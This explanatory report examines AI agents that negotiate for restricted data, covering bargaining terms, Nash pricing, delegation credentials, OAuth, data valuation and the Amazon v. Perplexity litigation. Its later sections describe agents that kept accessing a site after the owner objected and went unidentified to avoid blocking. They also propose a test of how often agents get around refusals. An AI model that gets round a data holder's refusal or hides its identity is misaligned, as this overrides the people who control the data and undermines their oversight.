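# AI systems that negotiate for access to data: incentives, permissions and trust

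## What is negotiated, and between whom

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as searching a catalogue, ordering a part, or making and accepting offers. Much of the data that agents could use is not on the open web. Hospitals, factories and research laboratories hold it, and they can refuse access, charge for it or attach conditions. An agent that needs such data has to reach a deal with the person, institution or machine that controls it.

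In a hypothetical case, a company that makes alloys for ships has an agent looking for a composition that resists seawater. The agent learns from a conference abstract that a university laboratory has measured how 400 candidate alloys corrode in salt water. The laboratory has published only one summary chart, so the agent writes to ask for the full measurements.

Requests of this kind arise because of where scientific data is held. *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* (Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that in biology, chemistry and materials science, the experimental data an agent needs is often not on the web, so the agent will have to deal with human scientists or laboratory platforms. It lists negotiating access to restricted datasets among the things that make acquiring data harder than searching for it. However, it is a position paper that sets out a research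 agenda and does not present an agent that can negotiate such access.

### The parties and the four pairings

The requester is the party that wants access. In the alloy case an agent makes the request, but it acts for the company, which is its principal. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is responsible for what the agent agrees to. The data holder is the person or organisation that controls access to the data. At a university, the data holder is often the institution rather than the scientist who took the measurements. For example, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and research agencies, has a template for data transfers between research institutions with separate entries for the provider and the provider's scientist (FDP 2017).

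If the measurements were of patients' blood rather than alloys, the deal would also affect the data subjects, the people the data describes, who usually take no part in the negotiation. The *Data Transfer Use Agreement Template*, a free form for academic projects, bars the recipient from passing data to third parties unless the provider agrees in writing and the transfer complies with the data subject's informed consent. A hospital and a drug company using that form could negotiate many terms, but they could not agree to share the data in ways the patients had not consented to.

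The two sides may deal through an intermediary, such as a marketplace that lists datasets or a data space, which is a network in which organisations share data under common rules while each keeps control of its own. *Sharing data better makes AI work better and vice versa* (Turkmayali, 2026) describes members of data spaces negotiating terms for each dataset and each intended use. It was written for the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA), which promotes such networks. Even before negotiation starts, an intermediary's rules limit what either side can offer.

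A person or a machine can negotiate for each side, which gives four pairings. The familiar pairing is two people, as when a research manager e-mails the head of the laboratory and lawyers draft the contract. In the alloy case, an agent asks and a person answers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that a similar arrangement already exists in the commerce of goods, where Walmart uses negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for small purchasing contracts across thousands of suppliers.

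An AI system can also act for the data holder and answer a human requester. *DAVE* (2026) describes a prototype language model that answers on behalf of a data holder and discloses only what the holder's usage policy allows. A usage policy is a machine-readable statement of what may, may not and must be done with the data. The model enforces terms the holder has already set, and the work so far is mostly a design. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which both sides use AI agents. A novelist, Alice, has an agent that deals with the agents of AI companies that want her text, and it grants access, refuses it or proposes terms.

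The pairing of negotiators can affect who gains from a deal. In Project Deal, a trial run by the AI company Anthropic, agents traded employees' personal belongings without human intervention. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The size of that advantage may not carry over to data, because corrosion measurements are harder to describe and value than used belongings, but it still gives a laboratory a reason to care about what kind of negotiator is writing to it.

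### The terms

A buyer of steel mostly cares about quantity, quality, delivery and price. A buyer of data has to settle what it may do with the goods after they arrive. Gheisari, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *MINiDM*, a simulated negotiation system for data marketplaces, let agents bargain over six terms. In the alloy case they might look like this:

- Which part of the data. The company asks for all 400 alloys; the laboratory may prefer to release only those it has finished checking.
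- Who receives it. The company's own research group is one answer, and its contractors and parent company are another. The later version of the US template, FDP (2024), has an attachment for naming permitted collaborators.
- For how long. The company could get a single download, or two years of access with updates.
- For what purpose. Designing one alloy is a narrower use than training a model that the company will sell. Sample purposes in a template from UNSW (2025), the University of New South Wales, run from benchmarking another project's results to developing a prototype for manufacturing.
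- Which actions the company may take: read the data, analyse it, combine it with other data, pass it on. The framework in WUR's *Data sharing agreement*, from Wageningen University in the Netherlands, offers "no derivatives" as an optional condition.
- Price, which can be a fixed sum, a recurring fee or a payment that depends on results.

The UNSW template adds a field for the method of access. The method matters because the laboratory can revoke a login to its own server much more easily than it can take back a file stored on the company's server.

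Negotiations over experimental results involve two more terms, credit and an embargo, which a scientist may care about more than the money. Credit can mean a citation, an acknowledgement or co-authorship. During an embargo, the company may use the measurements but may not publish them, so that the laboratory's doctoral student can publish first. Patent offices publish applications, so a patent filing by the company could also reveal the results. Early publication by the laboratory could make the company's invention unpatentable, so the company may want an embargo on the laboratory too.

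The academic templates cover most of these terms, but not a commercial price. UNSW says its standard agreement specifies the data, the purpose, the period and any limits, such as removing identifying details or destroying the data afterwards. It reserves the agreement for non-commercial purposes. The 2017 FDP form includes money only as reimbursement for preparing and transferring the data. A company that wants measurements to help it sell ships' fittings would probably need a different contract, which would leave the two sides more to negotiate.

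### Permission, posted price and bargaining

People use "negotiation" for exchanges that have little in common. The exchanges differ in what the requester can do after receiving the answer.

A phone app that asks for a user's location is asking permission, which the user grants or refuses. An agent that wants its own user's data also needs permission, but it may not know in advance which files a task will require, and interrupting the user each time defeats the purpose of automating the task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) therefore argues for a system that decides on the user's behalf. This is not negotiation, because the agent and the data holder are on the same side and neither is trying to get better terms from the other.

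A posted price is set in advance, and the requester can only accept or decline it. Alice's agent might offer her novel free for non-commercial text mining and charge ten cents for commercial use, and a web crawler that declines gets nothing. Payment gates for web crawlers work the same way, and most access that machines buy today appears to be sold at posted prices.

Bargaining begins when the requester can answer with different terms and the answer can change the deal. The usual model is the alternating offers protocol, which *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues, 2022) sets out. One side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-offer. They take turns in this way until someone accepts, a deadline passes or one side walks away. Alice's agent would move from a posted price to bargaining if it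 read the crawler's counter-proposal and was free to agree to it.

Filipczuk and colleagues also tested whether the difference matters to people, using an experimental tool on participants' phones and their real private data. Under the take-it-or-leave-it approach, users had to accept every permission a service requested. Under the alternative, an agent negotiated with the service and showed the user a possible agreement, which the user could accept or override. Users who could negotiate shared data about 2.5 times as often but regretted the same percentage of their decisions to share.

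This is some of the little evidence on bargaining over data that involves real people, and it offers support both for and against bargaining. Because users regretted the same percentage of a larger number of disclosures, they regretted more disclosures in total. The take-it-or-leave-it users also could not grant only part of what the service requested, so some of the increase in disclosures may come from being able to choose what to share. A simple menu of permissions would allow that choice without bargaining.

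### Where the price can fall

Suppose the laboratory will not hand over the measurements for less than 20 thousand dollars, because a technician would have to spend weeks cleaning and documenting the files and a rival group might benefit. This figure is the laboratory's reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept rather than walk away. The data would save the company 60 thousand dollars on tests. If the company has no other way to get the results, that is the most it would pay, so its reservation value is 60 thousand dollars.

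Any price between 20 and 60 leaves both sides better off than no deal. This interval is the range of possible agreement, and its width, 40, is the total gain the two sides can divide. If the laboratory had needed at least 70, no price would have been acceptable to both sides, however skilled the negotiators.

The range does not say where the price will land. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer, now known as the Nash bargaining solution: the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. At a price p the laboratory gains p − 20 and the company gains 60 − p, so the task is to find the p that makes

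(p − 20) × (60 − p)

as large as possible. A price of 30 gives 10 × 30 = 300, and a price of 50 gives 30 × 10 = 300. The product peaks halfway between the two reservation values, at a price of 40, where each side gains 20 and the product is 400.

Nash laid down conditions for a reasonable settlement and showed that only maximizing the product of the two sides' gains meets them all. No other settlement should be able to make one side better off without making the other worse off, and two parties in identical positions should be treated alike. The settlement should not depend on the units in which each side measures its own gains, or change when someone removes options that the parties would not have chosen. The split is equal here because a dollar is worth the same to both sides. A laboratory that badly needed the money and feared losing the deal would get less than half under the same rule.

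A party's outside option, meaning what it gets if no deal is made, affects both the range of acceptable prices and the Nash price. Suppose a commercial testing firm offers to run equivalent measurements for 50. The company would no longer pay the laboratory more than 50, so the range shrinks to 20–50 and the Nash price falls from 40 to 35, although the data is as useful as before. A second bidder helps someone selling a used microscope because the microscope can be sold only once. The laboratory can sell copies of its measurements to both bidders, so a rival offer improves its bargaining position mainly when the alloy company insists on exclusive access.

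Bargaining over other terms as well as price can increase the total gain to be divided. Suppose the laboratory values a one-year embargo at 15 and the embargo costs the company 5. With the embargo in the contract, the laboratory would accept as little as 5 and the company would pay at most 55. The total gain rises from 40 to 50, the Nash price drops to 30, and each side gains 25 instead of 20.

This assumes that both sides know both numbers, which in practice they don't. The laboratory has a reason to say it needs 45, and the company has a reason to say the data is worth 30. If both stick to those claims, they miss a deal that would have benefited both. A posted price can also prevent a deal. The company would buy at 50 but walk away at 65, and the whole gain of 40 would be lost. The company may not even know its own figure, because a buyer must see information to value it but no longer needs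 to pay once it has seen it (the inspection paradox).

### From rule-based agents to language models

Researchers have worked on negotiating programs since the early 1980s, when the Contract Net Protocol had machines hand out tasks by inviting bids. Those programs followed fixed rules and exchanged offers in fixed formats. In the late 1990s the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, tried to apply the idea to personal data with its Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). A W3C protocol note (1998) includes a scenario in which the user answers a website's proposal with a counter-proposal. Cranor (2002), who worked on the project, recalls in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities* that the designers first limited negotiation to one round, in which the website made all its offers up front, and then removed it altogether, partly so that websites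 could adopt P3P without special software on their servers. Language models have since removed one obstacle, because an agent built on one can read an ordinary e-mail from a laboratory and write back. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a recent international competition that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents.

Very little AI negotiation is currently used to get data. The commercial systems mostly buy goods. NEC (2025), the Japanese technology company, announced a service that negotiates delivery dates and quantities with parts suppliers. NEC reported that in a November 2024 trial covering about 1,300 parts, 95% of agreements needed no help from purchasing staff, and an adjustment took about 80 seconds instead of hours or days.

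The closest example to the alloy case is a pilot by NEC and EverySense Japan, in which one agent represented a buyer of data and another a seller. Turkmayali (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments*, reports that the two agents agreed on the characteristics of the data, the conditions for sharing it and the price without human intervention, in around 80 seconds and with an automated agreement rate of about 95%. NEC gave the same two figures for its parts trial. The two trials may have had the same results, or one account may repeat figures from the other. Until someone publishes the pilot's results separately, the figures are weak evidence about negotiations over data. The agents did not make a binding contract, which was left to the companies.

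IDSA presents its pilots as proof that the approach works in practice, but Turkmayali concedes that there is no agreed specification yet for how an organisation declares that an agent acts for it. In *From Data Spaces to Agent Spaces*, Polleres, Rincon-Yanez and colleagues (2026) are more cautious and call the integration of data spaces with language models and AI agents unclear.

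## Who may agree on whose behalf

The alloy company and the university could agree on a price of $40,000 and still not have a valid deal. The company must have authorised its agent to make the offer, and the university must have the right to let others use the measurements. If the data describes people, they must have consented to the sharing, or the law must allow it on other grounds.

If a company tells its agent to spend no more than 30 thousand and the agent offers 40 thousand, the company may refuse to pay. The person who supplies the data may also have no right to give it away. Suppose a steelmaker funded half of a set of corrosion tests in return for three years of exclusive use, and the scientist who ran the tests agrees to the agent's request and sends the file. The steelmaker may try to stop the company from using the measurements. Similarly, a hospital might sell a drug company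 blood results from patients who had agreed only to diabetes research at that hospital.

Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. The company can approve its agent's offer after the fact, which lawyers call ratification, and the steelmaker can give up its exclusive rights, probably for a fee. The hospital can ask its patients for broader consent, but their answers come too late for records it has already sent. An agent buying patient data therefore has to check the consent before it takes delivery, whereas a mistake about its own spending limit can often be fixed afterwards.

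The *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on digital identity standards, starts from the principle that no automated system generates its own authority. A system can only use authority from a principal who holds the relevant right or has received it from someone else. So however many programs there are between the company and the laboratory, someone has to be able to trace the offer back to a person or organisation that was entitled to make it.

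### Whether an agent can bind its principal

In law, an agent is traditionally a person who acts for another person, the principal. An agent can bind the principal mainly through actual or apparent authority. The agent has actual authority if the principal told them to make that kind of deal. Apparent authority exists when the principal's behavior gave the other side good reason to think the agent was authorized to make the deal, even if the agent's private instructions were narrower.

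An AI system is not a legal person, so it does not fit this definition. American law has mostly treated a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an offer the program sends counts as the user's offer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody on either side reviewed the terms. If the university had no way of knowing that the alloy company had set a limit of 30 thousand dollars, the company would probably have trouble using that limit to escape the 40 thousand dollar offer.

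That law's drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules. In their official comments, they raised the possibility that later programs would act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law. A language model can misread an e-mail and accept a term that nobody at the company would have accepted. Courts have not settled how far the company would be bound by such a term, particularly if the laboratory noticed the mistake and kept quiet.

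The data holder has the same problem when it uses an AI system to answer requests. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about misleading information rather than a contract, but a university that lets a chatbot describe the terms of its datasets should probably expect to be held responsible for those descriptions.

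The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is for a person to sign. Turkmayali describes a negotiating role for agents in data spaces in which the agent proposes and counter-proposes terms and a human approves the final agreement. Requiring approval gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive. It also works only if the agent can identify which actions amount to agreeing. An agent that clicks "accept" to download a sample file may have committed the company to a licence before anyone there has seen it.

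### The people in the data

Data protection law restricts what the two sides can agree on for the blood results, but not for the alloy measurements, which concern only pieces of metal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A program cannot be a controller, so if an agent obtains patient records that it should not have, the drug company that sent it is responsible.

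The hospital needs a legal basis to disclose the records, and the drug company needs one to use them. Consent is one of the six legal bases in the GDPR. The others include a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, and a legitimate interest that the patient's interests do not override. Health data needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research. Patients who consented can withdraw their consent at any time. If the drug company has negotiated two years of access with updates, the hospital may have to drop some patients from later updates, and the contract should allow for that.

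For the alloys, purpose was one of the terms the two sides could trade. They have less freedom to do so with patient data, because the GDPR bars a controller from reusing data in ways incompatible with the purpose it collected them for, with some leeway for scientific research. A hospital's agent could not accept a higher price for letting a buyer use the records in advertising.

Sometimes the law also determines how data may be accessed. *Data spaces provide the governance layer AI needs* (Turkmayali, 2026) notes that the European Health Data Space Regulation mandates "compute-to-data" approaches when someone reuses health data for a purpose other than care, so the analysis runs where the data is held and the data does not leave. A hospital would therefore not be free to send a copy for such a purpose, even if an agent persuaded it to agree.

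Using an agent can also bring another party into the deal. Many agents run on a language model hosted by an outside firm, so whatever the agent reads passes through that firm's servers. Under the GDPR, the firm would usually be a processor, which handles the data on the drug company's behalf, and the drug company would need a contract with it. A hospital that trusts the drug company may know nothing about the outside firm, so it has good reason to ask about it.

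A data space can help with some of these checks. In Turkmayali's description, each dataset carries a record of its origin, collection method, licence and limits on use, and the buyer can verify the attached certificates without contacting their issuer. An agent could then reject a dataset whose permitted uses don't cover its task. The agent would still rely on the hospital to have described its consent forms correctly.

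### A credential for agents

A laboratory that receives a message from an unfamiliar agent cannot tell from the wording whether the alloy company sent it. As a remedy, the data space association IDSA proposed a credential called the Delegated Agent Participant ID in its July 2026 position paper, *Data Spaces and AI* (edited by Turkmayali). The credential is a digital record with a cryptographic signature that lets the recipient check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it.

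Before any data changes hands, the laboratory's connector, the software through which a member of a data space makes exchanges, verifies six elements of the credential. In the alloy case they might look like this:

- The organisation. An identifier tied to the alloy company as a legal entity, so that the laboratory knows whom to hold liable.
- The agent instance. A temporary identifier for this particular session, which separates the agent now asking from another copy that the company ran last week.
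- The model. Which language model does the agent's reasoning.
- The tools. A profile of the outside capabilities the agent may use, for example a statistics program or a materials database.
- The purpose. A machine-readable declaration, such as designing one seawater-resistant alloy, which has to be compatible with the laboratory's usage policy.
- The assurance level. A grade of trust, backed by test certificates or accreditations.

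Turkmayali distinguishes three layers of identity because they change at different speeds and different people answer for them. The company's identity is permanent, the agent's lasts only as long as its task, and the tools' identity changes with each new software version. If something goes wrong, keeping these layers separate makes it easier to find out whether the company asked for the wrong thing or a tool had changed since its last test.

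The credential also covers agents that delegate work to other agents. Suppose the alloy company's agent asks a second agent, run by a consultancy, to check the measurements for errors. The second agent inherits the first agent's purpose and assurance level, along with the usage policy and legal liability. It could check the corrosion results for the alloy project, but it could not add them to the consultancy's own database. Under this arrangement, which Turkmayali calls cascading delegation, no sub-agent can access data or take actions beyond the original organisation's authorisation.

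The elements do not all give the laboratory the same assurance. Cryptography can establish that the credential belongs to the alloy company, but not that the company will stick to the purpose it declared. Knowing the model's name is also of limited use because, as Turkmayali notes, an agent's behaviour can change with a model update or hostile inputs. More generally, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, credentials necessarily simplify the legal and organisational arrangements they stand for. Six fields could hold little of a rule that, for example, lets the alloy company's agent commit to 30 thousand dollars unless the research director is on leave, in which case the finance office has to approve.

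The credential also shows the laboratory only that the alloy company has authorized the agent. The alloy company can't tell from it whether the steelmaker has exclusive rights.

Turkmayali lists two other open items besides the missing specification for declaring that an agent acts for an organisation. There is no agreed way to publish a model and its tests so that others can check them, and no agreed way to govern cascading delegation at scale across organisations. The assurance level depends on the tests, so without a common way to publish them, the laboratory would have to trust a level assigned by an unfamiliar tester. An IDSA task force is working on the open items, and an international testbed is planned.

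Turkmayali argues that the necessary mechanisms already exist and only need to be applied to agents. Deutsche Telekom, whose subsidiary T-Systems supplied one of the paper's case studies, more cautiously writes that the mechanisms "may transfer naturally" to dealings between agents. The case study is RoX, a German project in which competing robotics companies and research institutes share machine and process data. The data sharing is running and has supported live demonstrations with robots, but the agents meant to work on top of it are still only planned.

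Even a finished credential would not give an agent access everywhere. *AI and Dataspaces*, a chapter of IDSA's rulebook, distinguishes agents that use contracts their organisations have already negotiated from agents that find a dataset they have no prior access to. Depending on the data space, the second type may first have to hand over to people, who join the network and negotiate the contract, unless the data holder supports direct negotiation with machines.

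### Delegation through existing login systems

Another approach builds on OAuth, a standard used when a user lets one app read their calendar in another. The user logs in at the service that holds the calendar and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then gives the app a token, a string of characters that the app presents with each request. The app never sees the user's password, and the user can cancel the token later.

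One advantage of OAuth over the IDSA credential is that it is already used all over the web, but it solves a different problem. The user of a calendar app already has a right to the calendar and passes on part of that right. The alloy company has no right to the corrosion measurements until the laboratory agrees, so before then it has nothing to pass on to its agent. OAuth suits the stage after the deal, when the company has an account on the laboratory's server and wants its agent to use that account.

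Material from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists three ways in which OAuth is an imperfect fit for agents. OAuth relies on the user understanding and approving access to specific resources, whereas the user of an agent says what they want and leaves the agent to decide how to get it. It also relies on fixed scopes, which an agent often cannot list in advance, and it uses short-lived tokens, while an agent's tasks can last hours or days. The objection about tokens is the weakest, because OAuth already lets an app renew an expired token without asking the user again.

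The ITU material suggests that users should first delegate their intent, and the system should then authorise each of the agent's actions based on it. But somebody has to decide whether an action matches the intent. If an engineer asks for an alloy that resists seawater, buying all 400 measurements could be within the request or well beyond it. A list of scopes is clumsy, but two people reading it will usually agree on what it permits.

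Chains of agents are difficult for OAuth too. An extension from 2020 lets a token name the user, the program now acting for the user, and the programs that handled the task earlier. But a service must base its decision only on the user and the current program, and the earlier names are only for information. The laboratory would see that the alloy company's agent had passed the task to a consultancy's agent, but it could not use that fact to decide on access. Engineers have drafted further extensions that would let a service check that a particular person granted the original authority and that no agent in the chain expanded the authority it was given.

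Another document from the Decentralized Identity Foundation gives a list by the computer scientist Marc Stiegler of ways people share access in the physical world, which is useful for assessing these schemes. People can share part of a permission, pass on one they received, and combine permissions from different sources in a single request. The IDSA scheme is designed to handle passing permissions on, since a sub-agent inherits the limits. Combining permissions is harder because their limits might conflict. If the alloy company's agent analysed the corrosion data together with a shipyard's repair records, for example, it would be subject to limits from two data holders.

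### When the user agrees and the platform objects

An engineer at the alloy company might already have an account on the laboratory's website and ask an agent to log in and collect the measurements. The engineer has agreed to this, but the university that runs the website may not want agents on it. US courts have been considering this kind of conflict in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The case concerns shopping rather than research data, but the central question is whose permission an agent needs.

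Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside the user's password-protected account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity chose not to have the browser send a label, known as a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon detect when the assistant was active and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar Californian law.

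Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company, according to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary. In March 2026 the district court followed that precedent and ordered Perplexity to stay out. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, an agent could break the law by continuing to enter accounts after the website had prohibited it, even with the user's permission.

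The Ninth Circuit lifted the order against Perplexity's Comet browser on 4 August. *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* in the National Law Review explains that the court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the judges worried about criminal liability for ordinary users and applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

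The court found that Perplexity was probably not the one accessing Amazon, so it did not matter for this claim whether Perplexity had authorisation. The court did not rule that the user's permission is enough. An agent that ran on its maker's own servers and logged in from them with the engineer's password would look much more like Power Ventures. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog likewise stresses that the court kept its opinion narrow and declined to extend it to other facts or laws.

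Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that Amazon accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

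Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge cut some of the lawsuit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which it still has to prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

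Contract may now be the university's more dependable tool. The university can forbid agents in the terms the engineer accepts when opening an account, and close the account if the engineer breaks them. That gives it a remedy against the engineer and perhaps the alloy company. Its claim against the firm that made the agent is less certain, because that firm may never have accepted the terms.

### What happens after a refusal

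An agent that is refused access can stop, ask its principal what to do, offer better terms, look for the data elsewhere, or try to get in anyway. Perplexity kept its assistant on Amazon after Amazon had objected, and defended this in court. Amazon also asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Meta declined, and on 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see people's passwords.

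Data holders have faced similar conduct outside shopping. Reddit is suing companies that it accuses of scraping data for Perplexity. One of them, the Lithuanian firm Oxylabs, argued that it should not be in the lawsuit, partly because it also offers its services for legitimate purposes. A New York federal judge largely rejected that argument in December, according to *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026).

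These disputes are weak evidence about whether AI agents respect a refusal. Amazon addressed its objections to Perplexity and Meta, people at those companies decided to carry on, and the assistants did what they had been built to do. Testing the agents themselves would require giving an agent a task, having a data holder refuse its request, leaving a way around the refusal, and counting how often the agent used it. The result would probably depend on whether the agent had been told to get the data by any means or to ask for it.

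The IDSA scheme assumes that agents will identify themselves. This is reasonable inside a data space, where a connector can reject any agent without a valid credential, but on the open web, an agent working in a user's browser can look just like the user. If identifying itself mainly gets the agent blocked, its maker has a reason to leave it unidentified, as Perplexity did. A website that wants agents to identify themselves may have to offer them something in return, such as faster access or a price they can pay.

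How well a data holder can enforce a refusal also affects the price. In the earlier example, the laboratory needed at least $20,000 and the alloy company would pay up to $60,000. Suppose the company could take the measurements without permission at a cost of $10,000, including engineering work and legal risk. It would then pay the laboratory no more than $10,000. The laboratory might lower its minimum, because refusing would no longer keep the data from the company, but it would be bargaining over a much smaller sum. If the university could reliably block agents, or if the expected penalty for taking the data were at least $60,000, the range would again be $20,000 to $60,000. The university's lawyers therefore have reason to care about *Amazon v. Perplexity* even if the alloy company never intends to take anything.

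## What the data is worth to each side

The alloy example has so far assumed that the laboratory's minimum is 20 thousand dollars and the company's maximum is 60 thousand. As well as the measurements themselves, the company's maximum depends on what it already knows and what else it could get, and the laboratory's minimum depends on who else will end up with a copy. Amounts in the alloy examples below are in thousands of dollars.

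### One dataset, many buyers

Economists call data non-rival because any number of people can use the same file at once. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that society may therefore gain when many firms use the same data, even after accounting for privacy.

Non-rivalry also affects the laboratory's minimum price. Suppose 15 of its 20 covers cleaning and documenting the files, and the other 5 covers the risk of helping a rival group. Once the alloy company has paid for the cleaning and documentation, the laboratory could sell a second copy to a shipyard for as little as 5.

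The risk of helping a rival can greatly raise the price a firm would need to share its data. According to Jones and Tonetti, firms may hoard data because they fear creative destruction, in which a competitor uses the data to displace them. A manufacturer with records of every failed batch from its furnaces might refuse any price a competitor could afford.

Buyers also care who else has the data. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) explains that a dataset usually loses value to a company when its competitors get it too, although it may gain value when the holders work together. Suppose a second alloy maker wants the corrosion measurements, and each firm would pay 60 to be the only buyer but 35 if both had them. The laboratory could get up to 70 by selling to both firms and up to 60 by selling exclusively to one. If each firm would pay only 25 when both had the data, the exclusive sale would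 bring in more.

In practice, sellers mostly choose to sell the same data more than once. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, compiled a list of AI data deals and found that most licences were non-exclusive and that exclusivity cost extra. They used company filings, announcements and press reports, so the list may leave out less publicised deals, including exclusive ones between industrial firms.

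Some data loses value as it spreads, even among people who do not compete with each other. If AI developers train their models on the questions in a test, the test stops measuring what the models can do. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this kind of damage "contamination."

### The gain in the buyer's result

A dataset's value to a requester is the improvement it makes to the requester's result. If H is the data the requester already holds, D is the dataset on offer, and U is the value of the best result the requester can reach with given data, then

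value of D = U(H and D together) − U(H).

For the alloy company, U might be the money it saves on testing. If it has no measurements of its own, it saves 60 by buying the laboratory's. If it had already tested 300 of the 400 alloys, the same file might save it only 15. That is less than the laboratory's minimum, so there would be no deal.

This definition also explains why some data holders have little bargaining power. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* notes that the marginal value of a single work in a massive training corpus is often close to zero. A novelist whose book is one of millions therefore gains little leverage by withholding it. The laboratory has more bargaining power because its 400 measurements could determine which alloy the company makes.

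A more accurate model does not necessarily earn or save the company money. If the measurements raise a model's accuracy in predicting corrosion from 90% to 92%, the company may still choose the same alloy and save nothing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that machine learning research generally measures data's contribution in technical terms rather than in prices.

### Sharing the value between datasets

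A requester often needs data from several holders, which makes it unclear how much each dataset contributes to the result. Suppose the laboratory's measurements, dataset A, are worth 60 to the company on their own. Another university has tested many of the same alloys, and its dataset B is also worth 60 on its own. Because the datasets overlap, together they are worth only 80.

The usual answer is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It is the average gain a dataset adds over all the orders in which the datasets could arrive. With two datasets there are two orders:

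- If A arrives first, it adds 60, and B then adds 80 − 60 = 20.
- If B arrives first, it adds 60, and A then adds 20.

Each dataset adds 60 in one order and 20 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of (60 + 20) / 2 = 40. The values add up to the total of 80, two datasets that contribute equally get equal shares, and a dataset that never improves the result gets nothing. These properties make the Shapley value an attractive way to divide money fairly.

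A real buyer, though, buys in one particular order. If the company already has B, the laboratory's data adds only 20, exactly the laboratory's minimum, so a deal would produce no gain. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (2020) notes that appraising datasets one at a time gives owners a reason to sell early if they fear that similar data will appear. The Shapley value removes that incentive because it does not depend on the order of purchase.

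A data holder can sometimes get more by selling last. Suppose A is a table of corrosion rates labelled only by sample number, and B is the list showing which alloy each number refers to. Each is useless alone, but together they are worth 80. The Shapley values are again 40 each, but whichever dataset the buyer acquires second adds the full 80. Its holder can demand nearly all of that from a company that has already paid for the first, so a careful buyer would settle both deals before paying for either.

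The Shapley value of 40 matches the equal-split price in the original alloy example only by coincidence. According to *Modern Data Pricing Models* (2023), the Shapley value measures the influence of data on a model, not market factors. It therefore leaves out the laboratory's costs and the company's alternatives. If the company paid both universities their Shapley values, it would have no reason to buy, because it would spend 80 on data worth 80.

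Calculating Shapley values can also take a lot of computation. With ten datasets, an exact answer may require training a model on each of 1,024 combinations, and with twenty datasets, on more than a million. In practice, researchers estimate the values by adding the datasets in randomly sampled orders and averaging the gain from each one.

The method can also reward cheating. Suppose the holder of B registers a copy of it under another name. The copy adds nothing to the result, but it gets the credit whenever it is added before the original. The average over the six possible orders gives B and its copy 46.7 together, instead of 40, and A's share falls to 33.3. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) proposes payments designed to resist copying. In its market, participants receive trained models rather than the data, so they cannot resell the data.

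### Free substitutes

The alloy company may be able to do without the laboratory. Suppose its agent could collect corrosion figures from other groups' papers, websites and databases, some of which forbid this use. The collection would be patchier than the laboratory's measurements, and worth 45 instead of 60. The company's lawyers put the expected legal cost at 10, for example a one in ten chance of paying 100.

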